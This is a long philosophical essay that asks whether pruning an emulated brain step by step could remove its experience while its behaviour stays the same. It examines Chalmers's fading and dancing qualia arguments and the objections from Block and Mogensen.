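# Fading qualia arguments and the stepwise pruning of emulated brains

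## How an emulated brain could be made cheaper, one edit at a time

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's brain as a computer program. Engineers would scan the brain, record its neurons and their connections, and run a model of them that behaves as that person would. People call such a program an emulation or an upload. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would have experiences. If it would, a narrower question is whether its owners could remove those experiences by trimming the program to save time and memory, even if they checked at each step that it still behaved the same way.

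The question goes back to Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money. In his scenario, a population of uploads say "I'm conscious" and are right. An optimizer then repeatedly compresses each of them into a smaller program with the same outputs. A very small program can print the words "I'm conscious", and nobody supposes that it feels anything. So at some point in the compression, the programs may begin to produce the sentence for reasons other than having experiences. Vladimir Slepnev, who has retold the scenario more than once, calls this possible outcome an "apocalypse by optimization, with nobody noticing". He adds that the company hosting an upload might never mention its optimizations, since the customer behaves just as before and a tenfold speedup is worth money.

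A compressed upload that behaves exactly like the original but has no experience would not be a zombie in the philosophers' sense. Zombies are physical duplicates of conscious people that have no experience, and many philosophers deny that they are possible. The compressed upload is a different machine with the same outputs, and it may produce them by different means, just as a quartz watch and a pendulum clock show the same time using different mechanisms. Its lack of experience therefore wouldn't show that experience made no difference to the original's behaviour. One can hold that consciousness helps produce behaviour in the original upload and still suspect that something else produces it in the compressed one.

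### What an upload is, and what it could lose

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. On these definitions, compression can gradually move an emulation toward being a simulation. Unlike the diary model, a perfectly compressed upload would answer the question about the childhood memory just as the original emulation would,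 so its answer would not reveal the change.

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. A person with a toothache is conscious in this sense, and a kettle presumably is not. Qualia are the felt qualities of experiences, such as the way a toothache hurts. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) contrasts biological theorists, who think that no nonbiological system can be conscious, with functionalists. Functionalists hold that a system's mental states depend on its functional organization, meaning the pattern of causal dependence among its parts, their states, its inputs and its outputs. Neurons can implement this pattern, and on this view computer chips could too. Chalmers leans toward functionalism. He admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but nobody knows how a system of neurons could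 be either, and he sees no principled difference that favours neurons.

Dai's scenario begins with a mind that already runs on a computer and assumes that this mind is conscious. A biological theorist will reject that assumption, and on that view there is no experience for the edits to destroy. For everyone else, the dispute over neurons and silicon is irrelevant, because the hardware can be the same before and after every edit and only the program changes. Functionalists still have reason to worry, because their theory implies that an edit is harmless if it preserves the relevant functional organization, and many of the edits an engineer would want to make do not obviously preserve it.

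Nobody can make a human upload yet, let alone prune one. The largest complete wiring diagram of a brain is that of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons in its central nervous system. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues could cite only a map of about a cubic millimetre of cortex in 2025, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined a model of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to a virtual body that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, and that the team chose some of the links between brain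 and body by hand. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an effort to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists expect to spend five years collecting, and notes doubts about its feasibility. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the emulation of a human brain as "likely a few decades away".

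A small experiment with a virtual fly has already shown that behaviour can be a poor guide to what produces it. Soon after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team released a paper on a hybrid they had begun the previous December, which attached a simulated nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They used deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to train a network that translated the worm's motor signals into leg movements, so that the virtual body walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceding that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The training may account for most of the hybrid's ability to walk, and walking is a far easier test than a lifetime of conversation, but someone who watched only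 the legs could have thought a fly's nervous system was controlling them.

### Seven kinds of edit

Hosts of uploads would have good reason to cut running costs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating even a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics processor they mention can hold, and a human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons. An efficiency edit is a change to an emulation that saves computing time or memory while keeping its outward behaviour the same. Pruning is a long series of such edits, each made to the result of the last. If each edit cuts the running cost by one per cent, then after 500 edits the program costs about a 150th as much to run as the original.

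"Outward behaviour" can mean the outputs a program actually produces or its full input-output behaviour, which is what it would output for every possible sequence of inputs, including conversations it never has. Some of the edits below preserve the full input-output behaviour, some preserve only the actual outputs, and some preserve neither exactly.

The most modest change is to replace the model of a single neuron with one that needs less computation. A detailed model divides the cell into compartments and follows the voltage in each. A "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, the sort Eon used, keeps a single voltage for the whole cell. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage, and it drifts back toward rest over time. When it crosses a threshold, the cell fires and the voltage resets. For a mouse neuron, Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 4 million operations a second, using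 models with one compartment and with five. The swap could therefore cut the arithmetic more than tenfold. If the simpler neuron sends the same signals at the same moments as the detailed one would have, the rest of the brain carries on as before.

An optimizer can also replace a larger circuit with a smaller one. Suppose 10,000 emulated cells in the visual cortex send other regions signals about the direction of motion. The optimizer records these cells' inputs and outputs, trains a network of 500 units to give the same responses, and installs it in their place. Other regions still receive the same signals, but the new units don't correspond one-to-one with the old cells.

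The program can also store answers instead of computing them. Suppose the circuit that sets the width of the upload's virtual pupil uses only the last six brightness readings, each of which can take ten values. There are 10⁶ possible histories, so a list of a million entries, which philosophers call a lookup table, can replace the circuit. The program finds the current history in the table and reads off the width. This saves time but uses more memory, and the table grows tenfold with each further reading that the output depends on. Philosophers also argue about a lookup table for a whole person, though it would be absurdly large.

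A different kind of edit deletes parts that a run never uses, where a run is one execution of the program with the inputs it actually gets. Suppose a copy of an upload exists for one week of bookkeeping and never thinks that week of a seaside holiday it had at the age of six. If the host can tell in advance that nothing will call up the memory, the host can delete it without changing any of that week's outputs. But the deletion might change what the upload would have said if a colleague had asked about the sea. Removing code that no input could ever reach is safer, because the upload's responses to inputs it never gets would also stay the same.

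Emulated brains may also contain duplicate parts. If forty cells always fire together because they get the same signals and respond in the same way, the program can compute just one, send its output everywhere the forty used to send theirs, and delete the other thirty-nine. It can do the same with a backup copy of a whole circuit that runs in step with the main one.

Few hosts would insist on perfection, so some edits will alter behaviour slightly. For example, storing the strength of each connection in 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the memory needed for those values by three quarters. The rounding errors might occasionally make the upload pause a little longer or say "large" instead of "big". No single edit of this kind would trouble the upload's friends, but the errors can accumulate over a long series, which cannot happen with exact edits.

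Finally, the host can outsource a faculty. For example, it could remove the machinery that the upload used for mental arithmetic and send every sum to a shared calculator, which would return the answer after a natural-looking delay. One calculator could serve thousands of uploads. The host could do the same with faculties that seem harder to give up, such as face recognition or word choice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined uploads that outsource themselves function by function.

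### Forbid every edit, or allow every edit?

Banning all such edits as a precaution would not work on an ordinary computer. Compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions for a processor, already work out constant values in advance and skip branches that make no difference. Moving an upload to a newer chip can change which shortcuts the machine takes, even if nobody decides to alter the upload. Creating the upload also requires simplification. Digitizing a brain turns continuous quantities into finite numbers, and hardly anyone proposes to model it atom by atom, so the builders must already have replaced each neuron with some approximation of what it does. Anyone who accepts that the first upload is conscious therefore already accepts that a brain can be simplified in many ways and still be conscious.

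The opposite rule would allow any edit that preserves behaviour. A hosting company would like this rule, and it resembles a common defence of uploading, which argues that if behaviour survives every step, consciousness does too. Dai's scenario casts doubt on that inference, because the rule sets no limit on how far the inner workings may change. If some program without experience has the person's full input-output behaviour, the rule allows the pruning to end there.

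Whether any such program exists is open to dispute. The tiny program that prints "I'm conscious" is a misleading end point, because it does not share anybody's input-output behaviour, as a second question would show. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which used pattern matching to turn its users' sentences back on them, fails almost as fast. A program that could take a degree, keep up a marriage and answer any question about its inner life might need something very like the original mind to do it. This reply is reasonable, and it makes losing experience through successive edits look harder than the bare story suggests, but it does not rule that loss out. Evolution built the brain under limits on energy, materials and time, and an optimizer working under different limits might find a different way to do the same job. Nothing would push it to keep whatever produced experience in the original, unless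 keeping it took little computation.

There ought to be a better rule between these two that specifies which edits matter and why. The best-known candidate comes from Chalmers, who uses the fading and dancing qualia thought experiments to argue that experience stays the same as long as functional organization does, provided that organization is described in enough detail.

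## The fading and dancing qualia arguments, premise by premise

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defended his principle of organizational invariance: if a system is conscious, then any other system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. For example, if Dave is eating a peach and a machine has the same functional organization as Dave, the principle implies that the machine tastes what Dave tastes, whether it is made of silicon chips or water pipes.

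A description of a system's functional organization lists its components and the states each can take, and gives the rules by which the next states and the outputs depend on the present states and inputs. It leaves out what kind of things the components are. For example, suppose one lamp lights when somebody presses a button, and another lamp always does what the first did one second earlier. Two children who raise their hands by the same rules have the same functional organization as the lamps.

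A brain has many organizations in this sense, because one can divide it coarsely, into two hemispheres, or finely, into neurons or parts of neurons. How finely one divides it is called the grain. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks neurons are probably fine enough. Whether this standard is strict enough for a pruned emulation is a hard question. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise Dave's sleeping twin might count as sharing his organization, even though Dave is tasting a peach and the twin isn't. Systems that meet both conditions are functional isomorphs.

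### What the laws of nature allow

Chalmers claims that the laws of the actual world rule out a machine that has Dave's organization and feels nothing, which makes such a machine naturally impossible. He can still imagine one, as many people can, and he finds no contradiction in the description. But we can also imagine a released stone hanging in the air, and we learn nothing about gravity from doing so. The host of an upload should care about natural possibility too, because the upload will run under the laws of this world.

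This also lets him defend the principle without holding that consciousness is nothing more than organization. Consciousness may be something further that accompanies the right organization by natural law. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism, and it is weaker than the functionalism of philosophers who identify experiences with functional states.

Opponents of functionalism had mostly argued from outlandish examples. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized like the neurons of a brain, and John Searle imagined the same organization in water pipes. Both expected readers to find it absurd that such a thing could be conscious. Chalmers replies, much as he does about silicon, that a mass of neurons seems no more likely to be conscious, and yet it is. Because there are intuitions on both sides and no experiment can decide between them, he turns to systems partway between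 a brain and its strange duplicate. He offers the resulting arguments as a way to compare the implications of each view. An opponent can still reject the principle, but must then accept something implausible about these intermediate systems.

Stories about replacing neurons were already familiar. Chalmers credits Zenon Pylyshyn and Steven Savitt, who discussed them in the early 1980s in response to Searle, as well as Tom Cuda in 1985 and Searle in 1992.

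### The fading argument

In the fading argument, Chalmers assumes the opposite of what he believes and derives a consequence that he thinks nobody should accept. The argument goes as follows, with the conscious person at the start named Dave, as in Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025).

1. Suppose that Dave has a functional isomorph, Robot, with chips in place of neurons and no experience at all.
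2. A series of systems leads from Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the last, and all of them are functional isomorphs of Dave.
3. Dave has rich experience and Robot has none, so along the series experience either vanishes at a single replacement or dwindles over many.
4. It does not vanish at a single replacement.
5. So there is a system in the middle, Joe, who is conscious but whose experience is much poorer than Dave's.
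6. Joe makes the same judgments about his experience as Dave makes about his own.
7. So Joe is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
8. A rational conscious being whose faculties are in working order is not so wrong about its own experience.
9. So there could be no such being as Joe, and Robot would be conscious after all.

The series of isomorphs in premise 2 exists only if a chip can do a neuron's local job. Chalmers gives each chip transducers, which turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and effectors, which turn its digital output back into signals for neighbouring neurons. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, an ordinary digital link can connect their chips, so eventually only the chips at the edge of the silicon region need transducers and effectors. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers adds that it does not matter how a chip produces its outputs,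 as long as its inputs and outputs match the neuron's. It could simulate the processes inside the neuron or look up each output in a table. He therefore already allows one of the optimizer's shortcuts, the lookup table, at least inside a single cell.

Neurons may do something that no computer can calculate. If so, Dave has no silicon isomorph, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. The principle can be true even if nobody can build an isomorph, because it concerns what isomorphs would experience if they existed.

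Premise 3 assumes that a loss of experience must be either abrupt or gradual. Mogensen denies this, because there may be no definite answer as to whether some systems in the middle of the series are conscious. Chalmers argues against an abrupt loss on the grounds that swapping a single neuron for its chip and back again would then make a whole field of experience vanish and return. One could even divide the swap into smaller ones, until someone's entire visual field depended on a few molecules. He also argues that no known fundamental law of physics has jumps like this, and that any particular place for the jump, such as when half or a quarter of the neurons have been replaced, would be arbitrary.

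Chalmers places Joe at a basketball game. In the same seat, Dave would see bright red and yellow uniforms, hear the crowd roaring and have a throbbing headache. Joe sees faded pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels only the slightest twinge. Shades of red that Dave would tell apart all look the same to him. Joe still exclaims at how bright the uniforms are and complains about the noise, because he is Dave's isomorph and Dave would do the same.

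Joe could say all this without believing it, so the claim that he makes the same judgments as Dave needs its own support. Part of that support is what Chalmers calls a functional construal of judgment. Judging that a uniform is bright red may just be a matter of being in a state with certain causes and effects. Light of a certain wavelength causes the state, and the state leads the person to match the uniform with a tomato, to remember it later as bright red, and so on. Joe has a state with all those causes and effects, so on this view he judges as Dave does.

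Readers who think there is more to a judgment than causes and effects still have to explain how Joe would come to a different one. Searle's version of the story contains a possible answer. As the chips go in, a patient finds he is going blind. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he sees nothing, but he hears his own voice say, beyond his control, that he sees a red object. His beliefs about his experience are true, but they no longer affect what he says.

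Chalmers replies that an isomorph has no room for these beliefs. The remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done without the surgery, when they would have been supporting ordinary thoughts about basketball. The chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. Nothing in the patient's head could therefore be his amazement or his wish to cry out, unless thoughts can change completely without any change in how the parts of the brain work. This reply seems right for isomorphs. It doesn't require the functional construal of judgment, only that a large difference in what somebody thinks must involve some difference in how the brain works.

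The claim that Joe could not be so wrong about himself is the most disputed part of the argument. Chalmers limits it to rational beings who are not distracted and whose faculties are unimpaired, and so sets aside patients who are blind but deny it. He also grants that experience fades in everyday life, as when somebody falls asleep. But a drowsy person's functioning fades too, and the person doesn't go on insisting that everything is vivid. A dog probably has a poorer experience of colour than a human being, but it is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe's experience would fade while he went on telling colours apart, and doing everything else, as well as Dave does. All the evidence comes from creatures in which experience and functioning have changed together. This gives some reason to expect the same in Joe, but nobody has ever observed a case in which functioning stayed fixed while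 experience might have changed.

### The dancing argument

Even if the fading argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has experiences of some kind. Robot might still see blue where Dave sees red, and the systems between them might see a range of other colours, without any of them having to be wrong. When they say that the uniforms are bright, the uniforms look bright to them, and when they say that two shades differ, the shades do look different. Their experience of what they call "red" differs from Dave's but fits the rest of their thoughts just as well. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) note in *Let's Dance!* that a general principle that experience and cognition must fit together cannot establish organizational invariance by itself, because two different experiences may both fit the same thoughts.

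Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, in which one subject has both experiences.

1. Suppose that Dave sees red when he looks at an apple and that a silicon isomorph of Dave sees blue.
2. Turn Dave into the isomorph in ten stages, replacing a tenth of his brain each time. At some stage, the experience changes by enough for a single person to notice the difference.
3. Take the two systems before and after that stage. Give the earlier one a copy of the later one's new circuit as a backup, with a switch between the backup and the original.
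4. Flipping the switch changes the subject's experience by a noticeable amount.
5. Flipping the switch makes no difference to the subject's functional organization, so the subject makes no judgment that anything has changed.
6. A rational subject who is paying attention can notice a large change in experience.
7. So no isomorph of Dave sees blue where he sees red.

The second premise follows from simple arithmetic. Let *d* be the largest difference between two colour experiences that a person could fail to notice, and suppose that red and blue differ by more than 10*d*. If each of the ten stages changed the experience by *d* or less, the total change would be at most 10*d*, which is not enough to get from red to blue. At least one stage must therefore change it by more than *d*, whether the colours change smoothly or jump about. Chalmers limits each stage to about a tenth of the brain because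 swapping half of it at once might produce a different person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the new one.

For simplicity, Chalmers makes the earlier of the two neighbouring systems an ordinary person, here called Dave, and calls the later one Bill. Bill is just like Dave except for a silicon circuit in one small region of the brain. When they look at an apple, Dave sees red and Bill sees blue. Surgeons now put a copy of Bill's circuit in Dave's head, next to the neurons that do the same job. Both circuits receive the same signals, so their states keep pace with each other, but a switch determines which one can affect the rest of the brain. While Dave is using his own neurons, the spare circuit makes no difference to him. After the switch is flipped, he is the same as Bill apart from some idle neurons, so he sees blue too. If somebody keeps flipping the switch, the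 apple changes between red and blue for Dave while he is looking straight at it.

Dave doesn't notice the change. He can't be startled or lose his train of thought, because the rest of his brain receives the same signals at the same moments whichever circuit is active. Thinking harder about the apple doesn't help. To notice the change, he would have to compare the present colour with a memory of the earlier one and conclude that they differ, but every step of that comparison goes as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. As with Searle's patient, nothing happens in his brain that could be the extra thought.

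Van Heuveln and colleagues object that a subject's experience could change from one set-up to another without the subject experiencing the change. Chalmers considers it wildly implausible that an attentive subject could miss such a change, and he warns that anyone who accepts the possibility will have trouble limiting it to this case. The molecules in a living brain change all the time while the cells keep functioning in the same way. If experience depended on such details, everyone's experience might be dancing now. People dismiss this idea because they trust themselves to notice large changes in their experience, but someone who believes that Dave's colours dance can no longer appeal to that trust.

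He also imagines having the circuit fitted in his own head. He expects to report a constant red and to become more convinced that experience depends on organization. But by design, he would say that nothing changed whether his experience stayed the same or danced, so his report would hardly be evidence for either view. The argument depends on how implausible it is that such a change would go unnoticed.

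Chalmers himself lists several gaps in the argument. Ten unnoticeable steps can lead from dark red to a slightly darker red, so isomorphs might still differ by a shade or two. The gap narrows if colour experience depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex, because a single swap could then replace all of it. The subject might also fail to notice a change at the edge of the visual field, outside their attention. A switch can't give Dave a different past, so the argument doesn't rule out that experience depends on a system's history. And a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't be swapped in directly. One could adjust its speed first, but the adjustment itself might alter the experience. Chalmers finds it arbitrary that experience should depend on one of these things and on nothing else besides organization. Speed matters for uploads, though, since a host may want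 an edit because it makes the program faster.

The switch also provides another argument against complete loss of experience. If Robot feels nothing, then somewhere between Dave and Robot two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably in how vivid their experience is, and switching between their circuits would make the subject's experience alternate between vivid and dull. In 1995, and again in *The Conscious Mind* a year later, Chalmers thought this a better argument against complete loss than the story of Joe. He thought an opponent might believe in Joe but would find it much harder to believe in an attentive subject who misses such a sudden and striking change. He later reversed this ranking. Mogensen cites a note in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010) where Chalmers prefers the fading argument.

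### Gradual uploading and the homunculi who double up

Also in 2010, Chalmers applied the fading argument to uploading, in the essay from which *Mind Uploading* is an excerpt. He imagines tiny machines inside a living brain. Each attaches to a neuron, learns how it behaves and which other cells it connects to, and takes over its work once it can imitate the neuron well enough, perhaps by sending the calculations to an outside computer by radio. Then it moves on to another neuron. If the machines do this correctly, the person behaves throughout as they would have without them, and in the end a computer is doing everything. Consciousness may vanish suddenly during this process, fade out, or stay, and Chalmers argues that it stays.

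His case against sudden loss is more systematic here than in 1995. Suppose that consciousness disappears when the machines replace some component. They could instead have replaced that component in ten smaller parts, one after another. Consciousness would then either fade across the ten replacements, which is gradual loss, or vanish with one of them, in which case the machines could divide that part into ten as well. In a brain of a hundred billion neurons, eleven rounds of this division lead to a single neuron. Anyone who believes in sudden loss must therefore say that a person's whole consciousness can depend on a single neuron or part of one.

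Chalmers also makes the choice between gradual and sudden loss more exact by supposing that we could measure the complexity of a conscious state, for instance by the number of bits of information in a visual field. The number would be high for an ordinary person and zero for an unconscious system. If the last system in the series is unconscious, the number either passes through intermediate values, which is fading, or skips them, which is sudden loss. He thinks this also answers Bostrom's suggestion that the quantity of a person's experience could shrink while its quality stayed the same, because the number of bits would still have to fall gradually or all at once. The faded beings in this version might have lost all visual experience but kept their experience of sound, or might see only in black and white, and they would still insist that nothing had changed.

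Chalmers predicts that gradual uploading would convince most people that consciousness survives the process. Someone whose sister seems the same as ever after part of her brain is replaced is unlikely to wonder seriously whether she still feels anything. The prediction is believable, but the family's confidence would be weak evidence that she does, because they would be just as confident if the new parts preserved only her behaviour.

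The fading argument also covers isomorphs that look nothing like a brain. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers spreads a silicon isomorph over many square miles, slows it down, and has people replace the chips one at a time, until the population of China is doing the work of the neurons. In the 1995 version, tiny people (homunculi) replace Dave's neurons one by one, each following the rules for a single cell. Then some homunculi take on a second cell, keeping a written record of each cell's state, and the spare ones leave. This continues until a single homunculus does all the work by reading and updating an enormous pile of records.

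This resembles Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Chalmers accepts that the last homunculus, similarly, need not feel Dave's headache. If anything feels it, the whole system does. The parts of that system are now marks on paper, and the homunculus's only role is to let them affect one another.

A computer that runs an emulation works much as this homunculus does. It has far fewer processors than the brain has neurons, so each processor updates many neurons in turn and keeps their states in memory. Doubling up reduces a hundred billion workers to one without pruning any of the records. There are still a hundred billion of them, one for each neuron, and each changes in response to the same other records as before. An optimizer could save a lot of computation and memory by discarding or merging records,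 but the argument doesn't justify doing either.

### One edit to an emulation

Neither argument depends on what a system's parts are made of. Chalmers says the reasoning about Joe extends to any isomorph reachable through a series of small steps that each preserve functional organization. Such a series can connect two versions of the same program.

Take an upload called Nora. Her program stores a voltage for each of a hundred billion emulated neurons and updates all of them ten thousand times a second. An optimizer finds a quicker way to calculate one neuron's next voltage, and the new code always returns exactly the same number as the old. If each neuron counts as a component and its voltage as its state, then the edited program has the same components as before, in the same states, and each depends on the others in the same way. It is a functional isomorph of the unedited program. (Somebody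 who divides the program more finely, and counts the intermediate sums in the old code as states, will say that the organization has changed. That is a disagreement about grain.)

Now suppose that the new code is harmful, so that a program that used it for every neuron would feel nothing. Nora has a severe toothache. The optimizer edits her neurons one at a time, and by the end there is no pain. If no single edit abolishes the pain, some program in the series feels only a dull ache. This program still judges the pain to be severe, because all its voltages, including those in the circuits Nora uses to judge how much her tooth hurts, are what they would have been without the edits. The program is therefore a rational, conscious mind that is badly wrong about its own toothache. If that is too implausible to accept, the new code was harmless, both in one neuron and in all of them.

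The dancing version is easier to arrange in software than in a skull. The program can contain both the old and the new code for Nora's visual cortex, and a stored digit that selects which one supplies the next voltages. An engineer flips the digit once a second while Nora looks at a red apple. If the two versions of the code produced different colour experiences, the apple's colour would keep changing for her, but she wouldn't notice, because the voltages are the same whichever version is in use.

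A long series of such edits is no more dangerous than a single one. If each program has the same organization as the one before it, the last has the same organization as the first, as long as the engineers keep to the same grain throughout. The savings are limited, however, because the program must still store a state for every neuron and update it from the same neighbours.

Both restatements require the edited Nora to make the same judgments as the unedited Nora would have made. We can tell that she does because the processes by which she judges are the same. In the edited program, the circuits that compare today's pain with yesterday's and then select the word "severe" pass through the same states in the same order. Isomorphism guarantees this, but different processes could produce the same input-output behaviour, so her saying the same words is not enough to show that her judgments are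 the same.

Chalmers relies on this difference when he considers whether his argument proves too much. If a similar series could lead from Dave to any machine that behaves as he does, however it works inside, the argument might show that all such machines are conscious. Chalmers answers that such a machine need not share Dave's judgments. A perfect actor can groan about a headache without believing that he has one. If a system halfway along the series were like the actor, its remarks about the bright uniforms might express no belief about its experience, so it might not be making the mistake that Chalmers finds so implausible in Joe.

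Chalmers makes a similar point about a different operation on Dave's brain. Surgeons rewire the inputs to its colour areas, so that red things have the effect there that blue things used to have. They also rewire the outputs, so that Dave behaves as he always did. His experience would almost certainly change, but nobody could tell from his behaviour. Chalmers doubts that simple rewiring could achieve this, because the outputs include memories and instructions to muscles, and working out the right ones might require a simulation of the whole area. But if the operation succeeded, it would preserve Dave's behaviour but not his organization. His colour areas would be in new states, and those states could support new thoughts. Chalmers imagines that, in Dave's place, he would notice the change, try to act on it, and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his movements. He would then be in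 much the same position as Searle's patient.

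## Can a rational mind be badly wrong about its own experience?

In each of Chalmers's arguments, a rational, attentive person is badly mistaken about his own experience. Joe thinks the uniforms he sees look bright to him, when they look pale. Dave stares at an apple and thinks nothing has changed, although his experience of it keeps switching between red and blue. Chalmers finds such mistakes too implausible to accept, so both arguments depend on the premise that a rational conscious being whose faculties are working isn't badly wrong about an experience it is attending to.

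Some philosophers might treat this premise as true by definition, because they think an experience is partly defined by its subject's ability to notice differences in it. Chalmers mentions this view but claims only that the laws of nature rule Joe out. In *The Border between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block reports a problem with this claim raised by the philosopher Adam Pautz. If Joe could exist under other laws, his absence from this world is a fact about this world, like the boiling point of water, and people usually learn such facts from evidence, not by thinking about imaginary cases. Chalmers does have some evidence, since in every familiar case conscious beings can generally judge their experiences accurately unless they are distracted or irrational. The main dispute is over how much this tells us about Joe.

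### A patient who knows the truth

Searle describes a patient who goes blind while his voice carries on describing red objects. The patient knows that he can't see, and only his speech is false, so the case doesn't contradict the premise that a rational mind can't be badly wrong about its own experience. Someone who trusts introspection but still thinks that chips destroy experience can therefore use the story.

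Chalmers replies that an isomorph's brain has no room for the patient's horror. He can just about imagine that a change of material might turn a few experiences from red to blue. But the patient goes from enjoying a basketball game to feeling trapped in a horror film. If a change of material could do that, the same organization would produce contentment in neurons and despair in silicon, which Chalmers considers far too arbitrary. Searle also suggests that the patient might slowly become paralysed, but a paralysed patient no longer functions as he did, so he isn't an isomorph and the principle doesn't apply to him.

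A subtler possibility is that Joe's beliefs are true because their meaning has changed. Block thinks that a person's concept of a kind of experience includes a sample of it, roughly as a paint chart includes dabs of paint. (He uses the idea against a different version of the argument, by the philosopher Michael Tye.) Joe's samples would be pale, so when he thinks "the uniforms look bright red to me", he might mean by "bright red" the pale colour he is now experiencing, and then he would be right. His neurons needn't do anything new, which avoids Chalmers's point about room. But the change in meaning can't make all of Joe's beliefs true. He also believes that he is experiencing twenty different shades of red when most of them look the same to him, and that belief is false whatever he means by "red".

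### Is anything wrong with Joe?

The premise covers only beings whose faculties are working. Chalmers says that Joe's are, but Block disagrees. Block thinks experience depends on the brain's biology, perhaps on its mixture of electrical and chemical signals, and he accepts that someone like Joe is possible. A healthy person's experience of pale pink normally leads them to judge that they are seeing pale pink. Joe has the pale pink experience but judges that he is seeing bright red. His introspection, meaning his ability to learn about his experience by attending to it, has stopped working, and Block asks why this isn't a pathology.

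Chalmers can answer that every part of Joe's brain responds to its inputs just as the same part of Dave's would. Block agrees that Joe is normal in that sense, but this sense of "normal" leaves out whether Joe's judgments match his experiences, and Block sees no neutral reason to leave that out. Functionalists have a reason, because they think experience can't go wrong while organization stays right, but the argument was meant to establish that claim. Chalmers could instead list the conditions that make people misjudge their experience, such as distraction and self-deception, and point out that Joe has none of them. Block replies that Joe's own condition belongs on the list, and that nobody can complete the list without empirical research into how experiences produce judgments in the brain.

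Block is right that the word "pathology" can't settle anything, but Chalmers can make his point without it. When we find people badly wrong about their own experience, we generally find other problems too, such as confusion or repeatedly walking into furniture. Joe's only problem would be the mistake itself. Mogensen, whose own reply to Chalmers concerns vagueness, finds Block's complaint understandable. But he also thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe, and he wouldn't be surprised if somebody repaired the argument.

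Block accepts that the case is odd but denies that this matters much. He illustrates his point with a theory he doesn't hold. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help cells keep their shape. Everyone whose introspection has ever been accurate had microtubules in their neurons, and Joe has lost many of his. If the theory is right, the accuracy of ordinary people's introspection gives no reason to expect Joe's to be accurate. The same argument applies to anything else the chips leave out.

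He also compares Joe's judgments with a text message he might send himself saying that he has just run out of milk, which is evidence that he used to have milk. If the world had come into existence a moment ago with the message already on his phone, the message would be misleading, and so would every other trace of the past. Nothing in our experience is like that, but this doesn't show that it is impossible. Chalmers uses almost the same example for the opposite purpose, saying that we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the idea that the world began five minutes ago. The comparison seems unfair to Joe in one respect, because nobody can set out to make a world with a false past, but engineers might one day put chips in a brain. That brain would be unlike every earlier one whatever happened to its experience, so the lack of a precedent is weaker evidence than it seems.

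### Blind patients who say that they can see

Some real people are badly wrong about their own condition. In Anton syndrome, people who have lost their sight through brain damage insist they can still see. Mogensen notes that Joe would be in a similar position if the chips replaced only his visual neurons and his visual experience disappeared with them. He thinks Chalmers needs to explain why an unnoticed loss of sight should be so much harder to accept in Joe than in these patients.

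Chalmers's explanation is that the patients aren't fully rational. A mind whose ways of forming beliefs are damaged can believe anything, including that it is Napoleon. Joe talks sensibly and draws reasonable conclusions, and a psychiatrist would find nothing wrong with him. He can also count the fingers a doctor is holding up and match the doctor's nail varnish to a colour chart, whereas a patient with Anton syndrome can't even say how many fingers there are. If Chalmers is right that such patients probably have no visual experience, the syndrome shows that a conscious person can be wrong about having a whole kind of experience. But the patients have also lost the ability to see, so it doesn't show that this can happen while everything else works normally.

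Block prefers an example about movement. When a doctor asks some people who are paralysed on one side of the body to raise the paralysed arm, they say they are raising it, even though they can see that it is lying still. He cites Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argue that the patients probably aren't hallucinating the movement. If so, they may be experiencing a motionless arm while claiming that it moves. Block admits that none of the many videos he has watched settles this, because the doctors ask whether the arm is moving and never whether the patient experiences moving it.

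He also admits that these patients are irrational in a way that Joe isn't. They fall over when they try to walk, because they don't know that one leg is paralysed. But he takes rationality to consist of reasoning, weighing things up and deciding, and he sees no reason why any of these must fail when experience stops informing judgment. Joe might draw sensible conclusions from bad information about his own experience, just as a detective misled by a lying witness can reason perfectly and still accuse the wrong person. This seems to be a real possibility, but the patients aren't an example of it, because both their information and their reasoning are faulty.

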